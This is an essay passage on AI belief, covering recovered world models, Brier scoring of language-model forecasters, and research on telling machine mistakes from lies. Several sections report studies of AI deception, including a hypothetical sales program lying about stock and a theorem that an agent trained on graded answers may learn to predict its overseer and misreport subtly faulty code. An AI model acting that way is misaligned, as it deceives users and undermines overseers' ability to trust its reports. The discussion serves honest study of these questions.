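Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows that the agent's policy encodes a model. The theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan, and they draw no deeper conclusion about what the agent knows. This caution seems right. A policy specifies what the agent would do for each goal and history, so a model recovered from it could simply summarize the agent's dispositions.

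Suppose one cart contains only a list. For *k* from 0 to 2 it flashes its lamp, for *k* from 3 to 9 it sounds its horn, and then it presses the button ten times. We can recover 0.3 from this list as easily as from any other perfect cart, but nothing in the cart stands for 0.3. A second cart stores 0.3 and uses it to work out the better choice each time. The two carts make the same choices, so we can't tell from the recovered model which one we have.

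The carts differ in what we have to change to make them act as if the door opened six times in ten. The switch from the lamp to the horn should now come when *k* reaches 6, so in the first cart we have to rewrite the entries for 3, 4 and 5 separately. In the second cart we change one number, and all three choices change. That number represents how often the door opens and combines with different goals to guide different actions, which makes it a much better candidate for belief. Brandom would probably still want the cart to be able to defend that estimate.

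A list of this kind would not work for a truly versatile agent. Cifuentes notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so no machine could store an answer for each one. To do well at all of them, an agent would need to use the same information for many goals. But this argument depends on the limited storage of real machines, not on the theorem, whose proof uses only a small number of goals.

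Researchers have found reusable information of this kind in at least one network. Richens and Everitt describe a study in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, and the network developed an internal representation of the board. When the researchers altered that representation, the network's predictions changed to match the altered board, even when the new position was unlike any in its training. This is strong evidence that the network used the representation. However, the representation covered only the current position, whereas a world model represents how likely each action is to lead to each outcome.

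A belief should also last. In the theorems of Richens and his co-authors, someone tells the agent its goal or how its surroundings have changed, and we recover the model by comparing its responses to many such inputs. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, ask what an agent must carry in its memory when nobody tells it which environment it is in. Suppose two warehouses have identical junctions, but the exit is to the left in one and to the right in the other. An agent that does well in both must arrive at the junction with different memories. The difference between the two sets of possible memories, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least

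1 − η₁ − η₂

Here η₁ and η₂ measure the agent's shortfall in each warehouse as a fraction of the reward lost by a wrong turn. If both are 0.1, the difference is at least 0.8. Someone who saw only the agent's memory, and who initially thought the two warehouses equally likely, could then identify the right one at least 90 percent of the time.

Such a memory lasts, varies with a fact the agent can't currently see, and guides its turn, which is much of what people mean by belief. But the memory might contain only an instruction to turn left. Yamin and colleagues can recover how the environment works only if they also assume that the memory is good enough to predict the value of actions for a rich set of further goals.

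In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) represent an agent's beliefs as a causal model of its environment, separate from the true one. The agent's credence in a claim is the claim's probability under its own model, given what the agent has observed. For example, a football referee who wrongly suspects his linesmen of taking bribes has a model in which their reports don't depend on whether a player is offside.

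This definition is useful because it allows an agent to be wrong about how the world works as well as about particular facts. But it doesn't specify which model belongs to a given agent. If we count any model we can recover from an agent's choices, the cart with the list believes that the door opens three times in ten. If we require a state that the agent uses for many purposes, only the cart with the stored number believes this.

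Someone who assesses only dispositions can ignore this difference as long as the door doesn't change, because the carts score equally. If a mechanic repairs the door and both carts can learn, the second can correct all its choices by updating one number, while the first has to correct its list entry by entry.

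## A language model scored as a forecaster

Neither cart outputs an estimate of how often the door opens, so we have to work out the 0.3 from the cart's behaviour. A language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text, will output an estimate when asked. If someone asks "Will the port reopen before March?", it might search the news and output "30 percent". In 2026, the best forecasting programs that use such models roughly matched skilled human forecasters. These programs are an attractive case for anyone who wants to assess a system without referring to beliefs, because we can check the answers by waiting until March.

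### Scoring a forecast

A single forecast is hard to judge. If the port reopens, 30 percent may still have been a sensible forecast, since events with a 30 percent chance happen fairly often. Over many forecasts, we can check whether the forecaster is calibrated, meaning that about 30 percent of the events it gives a 30 percent chance happen, and likewise for other probabilities.

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a broader measure in 1950. Let *p* be the probability a forecaster gives to an event, and let *o* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Then

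Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1.

Suppose four forecasters answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, and the answer to 30 of them turns out to be yes. The first always answers 0.5. Its forecasts are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability, because the 0.5 it gives to "yes" and the 0.5 it gives to "no" add up to 1. It misses by 0.5 every time, so it always scores 0.25. The second always gives the base rate, 0.3. It is perfectly calibrated, but it gives the same forecast for events that happen and events that don't. The last two each rate 20 events as likely, and 18 of those happen, as do 12 of the other 80.

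| Forecaster | Forecasts | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one half | 0.5 for all 100 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Base rate | 0.3 for all 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Careful sorter | 0.9 for the 20, 0.15 for the 80 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Overconfident sorter | 1 for the 20, 0 for the 80 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

The two middle columns come from a formula that another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, published in 1973. If *b* is the base rate,

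Brier score = *b*(1 − *b*) + miscalibration − discrimination

To measure miscalibration, we group the events by the probability they received, compare that probability with the share of events in the group that happened, and average the squared gaps. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's share and the base rate. The overconfident sorter is badly calibrated but still beats the forecaster who knows only the base rate, because it separates likely events from unlikely ones.

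The Brier score also gives some credit for coherence. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two candidates a 60 percent chance of winning, and exactly one of them must win. Its squared errors add up to 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whoever wins. Giving each candidate 50 percent would have reduced the total to 0.50. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that for any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set has a lower total squared error whatever happens.

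These scores measure accuracy, calibration, the ability to tell cases apart and, indirectly, coherence, all of which we want from a person's credences. They don't measure whether the forecaster had good reasons. A program that copied its answers from a prediction market, where people bet on events, would score as well as the market without examining any evidence.

### The results in 2026

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a series of tournaments called FutureEval that compares forecasting programs, or bots, with professional human forecasters. In the spring 2026 round, ten professionals had three days for each of 99 questions. The bots answered in the last hour and a half and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus picked the ten best bots by their results on other questions, and combined each team's yes-or-no forecasts by taking the median. When the answer to a question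 is yes, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026) reports that the bots averaged −0.26 per question in the summer round. They would score roughly that if the professionals always gave 60 percent to what happened and the bots gave 59.8 percent. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots averaged −20.03, which corresponds to the bots giving 49 percent when the professionals gave 60. The summer gap is far too small to show that either team was better. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94 percent of the time.

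When Wilson ranked bots and individual professionals together, the professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, so the result applies to the best bots, not to language models in general.

Anyone can enter the Metaculus Cup, in which participants earn points for staying close to the right answer for as long as possible. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an AI won it for the first time on 5 September 2026, and others came second and fifth. The questions included whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres, and how much Brent crude would cost. The winner's developer had spent less than 150 hours on his bot. A leaderboard in de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) shows AIs in first, fourth and fifth place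 two weeks before the end, so the lower places could easily have been different.

Language models have also been compared with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI models had probably caught up with superforecasters on the institute's own test. De Neufville, who works with a forecasting company, explains that "parity" here means the results are statistically indistinguishable.

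The range of circumstances matters here as it did for the thermometer. The Cup lasts four months, and Hindustan Times points out that it doesn't test the multi-year forecasts many institutions need. Another gap is conditional questions, such as how a Democratic victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the AIs of about a year earlier did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement but thought AIs were still behind the best superforecasters.

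### Whose belief?

Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic, says in The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that some customers already use these forecasts when making trading decisions. Suppose a trader reads "30 percent" and comes to believe that the port will probably stay shut. We can ask whether her belief is justified without asking what the model believes.

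In "Grounds for Trust" (2018), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed a theory of computer simulations that suits this case. Simulations often involve too many steps for anyone to follow. The theory, computational reliabilism, holds that a belief formed from a simulation's result is justified if the simulation is reliable. It is Goldman's process reliabilism with a computer as part of the process. People can judge a simulation's reliability by testing the program against its equations and against the world, checking whether its results hold when its assumptions change, looking at the record of similar simulations, and consulting experts.

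Durán and Karin Jongsma applied the theory to medical AI in 2021. In "Beyond Transparency" (2025), Durán extended it to machine learning more widely and argued that we can justify an algorithm's output without explaining its inner workings. This approach can use a record such as a good Brier score over many questions, but we still have to decide which questions count as similar to the one about the port.

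This is a sensible account of what the trader needs, and it doesn't require the machine to have beliefs. But the 2018 version assesses the trader's belief, so it doesn't replace belief altogether. If the model places its own bets and nobody reads the forecasts, that version has no belief to assess. The 2025 version comes closer to replacing belief because it applies "justified" to the algorithm's output itself, though in a looser sense than Goldman's.

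### What the number is about

To score "30 percent", we have to read it as the probability of a particular claim, and the figures alone don't determine which one. If we read the careful sorter's numbers as the probability of "no", its 0.9 becomes 0.1 and its 0.15 becomes 0.85, and its Brier score goes from 0.12 to 0.64. The program and the events are the same, but the program now scores worse than a forecaster who always answers 0.5.

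Ma and Valton (2023), one a philosopher and the other a machine learning researcher, discuss this problem in a footnote to *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief*. One says that people in machine learning often take a belief to be a probability distribution. The other says that the distribution is about a proposition, such as that it will rain tomorrow. They don't settle the disagreement. For scoring, the second view seems right, because we can't compare a probability with an outcome until we know which outcome would count in its favour.

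On Metaculus, people supply the content of the model's answers by writing the question, asking for the probability of "yes", and publishing the rules for settling it. Under a function-based theory of content, the model itself might be a source of content. If engineers adjusted the model according to how well its past answers matched events, it gives its present answers partly because earlier ones matched, so matching events could be the function of those answers.

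That history is ambiguous in the same way as the frog's. Metaculus staff decide how each question resolves, and presumably they sometimes make mistakes. A model that learned from their decisions might be predicting whether the port will reopen, or whether Metaculus will say that it has. The model's history fits both readings equally well as long as the staff make no mistakes.

A language model needn't have beliefs to be scored as a forecaster, since people can give its forecasts their content, as they do with road signs. Someone who wants to replace belief with reliable dispositions can therefore take a forecast's content from the question, as long as she admits that the questioner decides what counts as success. Ma and Valton call outputs such as "There's a 75% chance that Patient A has medical condition *m*" predictive beliefs, but think they would lose little by calling them belief-like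 states instead.

### A mistake or a lie

A shop's sales program might tell a customer "Only two lamps left" when there are 200 in the storeroom. The program may be mistaken about the stock, or it may be lying to hurry the customer. The words are the same in both cases, so any score that compares them with the actual stock will also be the same.

*Truthful AI* (2021) distinguishes three properties. A system is truthful if everything it states is true, honest if it states only what it believes, and undeluded if everything it believes is true. A system that is honest and undeluded must be truthful. But a truthful system need not be honest, since a system with a false belief may try to lie and tell the truth by accident. Of the three properties, only truthfulness can be checked without knowing what the system believes.

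We might try to detect lies by their effects. *AI Deception* (2023) defines deception in a way that doesn't strictly require an AI to aim at producing false beliefs, and argues that we can identify deceptive behaviour even if AI systems strictly speaking have no beliefs or goals. If 95 of the program's last 100 errors about stock made customers more likely to buy, coincidence is a poor explanation. But the program might have learned to overlook lamps in the storeroom because low figures led to more sales. Its errors would then be mistakes rather than lies, but they would show the same pattern.

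To tell these cases apart, we need to look at something else the program does. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues defined belief in terms of behaviour in "Honesty Is the Best Policy" (2023). Roughly, an agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed the claim to be true, and would act differently if it observed the claim to be false. Suppose the sales program also orders new lamps whenever it observes that few are left. These are the possibilities when there are really 200 lamps in stock.

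| What it tells the customer | Does it order more lamps? | What it believes on this definition | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Only two left" | No | There are plenty | Dishonest and false |
| "Only two left" | Yes | There are few | Honest but mistaken |
| "Plenty left" | No | There are plenty | Honest and true |
| "Plenty left" | Yes | There are few | Dishonest but true |

Ward and colleagues count the first row as deception only if the program also intends to make the customer believe something false. They define intention by behaviour too. Roughly, the program intends this effect if the effect is its reason for saying "Only two left", so it would gain nothing by saying this to a customer who already thought so.

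This definition puts belief back into the account as a pattern of dispositions, so it reduces belief to dispositions rather than replacing it. It also requires an action besides the statement, so we couldn't use it if the program never ordered lamps or did anything else that depended on the stock. A Metaculus bot that only submits probabilities is in this position. We can score its forecasts, but they don't show on their own whether a bad one was a mistake or a lie.

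### Rewarding honest answers

A well-designed score may at least discourage lying. Suppose a forecaster's credence in an event is *q* but it reports *p*. The Brier score it should expect is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The expected score is lowest when *p* equals *q*. A forecaster with a credence of 0.7 that reports 0.9 should expect a score 0.04 worse than if it had reported 0.7. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. The rule uses only the report and the outcome. We need the credence only to explain why a forecaster that wants a good score should report honestly.

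Friedl and colleagues point out that a scoring rule works only where someone applies it, whereas users want a model to be honest even when no reward depends on its answer. They also study plain assertions, such as "The sun is shining", instead of probabilities. They define an honest answer as the one that is most probable under the agent's own model of the world. If a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99 percent of the time, some of his calls will be wrong, but they will still be honest, and nobody in his position could have done better.

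They prove that for a sufficiently capable agent with enough information, honest answers are exactly the true ones, in almost all environments of the kind they consider. Their main theorem shows why rewarding true answers may still not produce an honest agent. Suppose an engineer trains an agent to say whether pieces of code are correct, and she marks every answer correctly. The agent may learn to report whether the code works or to predict what the engineer would say. Both earn full marks in training. They differ only on code with faults too subtle for her to notice, where an agent that predicts her answers will say that the code works.

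No amount of checking in training can exclude the second agent if the training depends only on behaviour and doesn't favour one capable agent over another. Predictable mistakes by the engineer during training make this worse, because a fully capable agent will learn to repeat them.

Forecasting avoids part of this problem, since whether the port opens doesn't depend on what the engineer thinks. But if someone asks what would happen to the port under each of two governments, only one will take office, so nobody can ever check the other answer directly.

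*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tries to separate lies from mistakes in practice. It measures honesty by comparing a model's statement with its belief, and accuracy by comparing the belief with the facts. By "belief" it means something the model has taken in consistently and that guides its answers. The researchers identify a belief by asking about the same matter in ways that give the model no reason to mislead. This is a reasonable test for a model that lies only under pressure, but it compares answers with other answers, so a model that told the same lie however it was asked would look honest and mistaken.

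### Do language models have beliefs?

We could say more about lies if we knew whether models have beliefs. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that most theories of belief allow for AI systems with beliefs, or at least for language agents with them. Language agents combine a language model with a memory and a way to plan. Their example is a group of simulated characters in a virtual town called Smallville. Each character has a file of sentences that records what it observes. The language model picks out the important sentences, draws general conclusions from them and plans the character's day. One character, which started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited the other residents, asked what they would like to do, and used their answers in its plans.

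If beliefs are dispositions to act and think, a sentence in the character's file can be a belief when it makes the character behave accordingly. Dennett would say the character has beliefs and desires because we can hardly make sense of the conversations without mentioning the party. Schwitzgebel also counts conscious experience, so he would treat a character without it as a borderline case.

The argument is persuasive about these characters but weaker for a bot that only answers one question and stores nothing, because that bot has far fewer of the dispositions that count toward belief on these theories. Having fewer may not rule out belief on the loosest versions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that on some dispositional theories, even a simple reward-trained agent would have beliefs if it responded to changes in ways that served its goals.

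In "What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models" (2025), David Chalmers suggests a way to avoid the dispute. He says a system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief. He leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are real beliefs, since real beliefs may require consciousness. We could use quasi-beliefs to distinguish a mistake from a lie in the same way as Ward's definition. But quasi-beliefs still have content, so the term is more a new name for belief than a replacement for it.

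Researchers have also tried to find beliefs inside models. One method is to train a classifier, called a probe, to tell true sentences from false ones using the model's internal activity. In "Still No Lie Detector for Language Models" (2023), Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested two kinds of probe and found that they failed in basic ways. For example, probes that did well on simple sentences did badly on sentences containing "not".

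One of the methods looks for an internal signal that gives a sentence and its negation probabilities that add up to one. Truth fits this description, but so do other properties. If 80 percent of people would accept a sentence and the other 20 percent would accept its negation, a signal that tracked popular opinion would fit too. Levinstein and Herrmann don't conclude that models have no beliefs, and they reject the common argument that a model can't have any because it only predicts text, since keeping track of the truth may be a good way to predict text.

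Their later paper, "Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs" (2024), proposes that an internal state should count as representing a belief only to the extent that it is accurate, fits with the model's other such states, works the same way across subjects, and affects what the model does. The last standard, which separated the cart with the stored number from the cart with the list, matters because a probe might read the right answer from a state that the model never uses.

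### Answers that fit together, and actions that fit the answers

Two of these standards have counterparts in behaviour. If a model believes the port will probably stay shut, it should give about the same probability when someone rewords the question and act accordingly.

In "Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters" (2025), Daniel Paleka and colleagues tested forecasting models for consistency by asking them related questions, including rewordings, negations and combinations of claims. They measured inconsistency by how much a trader could gain by betting against the answers. If a forecaster gave both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60 percent chance of winning the same election, for example, a trader could profit whoever won. Forecasters with more consistent answers also tended to have better Brier scores. This suggests that we can learn something about a forecaster's quality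 before anyone knows the outcomes, though a forecaster that always gives the same bad guess can also be consistent.

Models have improved since then. de Neufville wrote in August 2026 that forecasting agents now understand that probabilities must add up to 100 percent.

Arka Pal and colleagues also looked at how models respond to new evidence, in "Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models" (2025). Suppose a model gives the port a 30 percent chance of reopening. It also says that tugs would return this week with probability 0.8 if the port were going to reopen, and 0.2 if it weren't. After learning that the tugs have returned, it should say

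(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.63

The models often gave a different figure when the researchers asked them directly, and for some the average difference was as much as 30 percent. When the models could bet on an outcome, they often didn't bet in the direction their own probabilities favoured. Models that were accurate or well calibrated had these faults too.

Those models are now out of date, but a 2026 contest led to similar complaints. Stair AI (2026), which sells tools for auditing AI agents, had 56 agents bet on matches throughout the football World Cup and recorded their reasoning. It reports that in 24 percent of bets, the agents acted against the outcome their own reasoning most supported.

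This figure is hard to interpret, because betting against the likelier outcome can be sensible. Suppose an agent gives Brazil a 60 percent chance of winning, and a ticket that pays a dollar if Brazil doesn't win costs 30 cents. By the agent's own estimate, the ticket is worth 40 cents, so buying it gains 10 cents on average. Stair AI's other main finding is better evidence of a mismatch. It calculates that 68 percent of the agents would have ended with more money if they had sized their bets to match their own stated probabilities, though luck over 103 matches may explain part of this.

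If a model's bets don't follow from its forecasts, it is doubtful that the forecasts reflect what it believes, at least on Ward's definition. The trader who only reads "30 percent" need not worry about this, because the forecasts can be just as accurate either way. She would have more reason to worry if she let the model place the bets.
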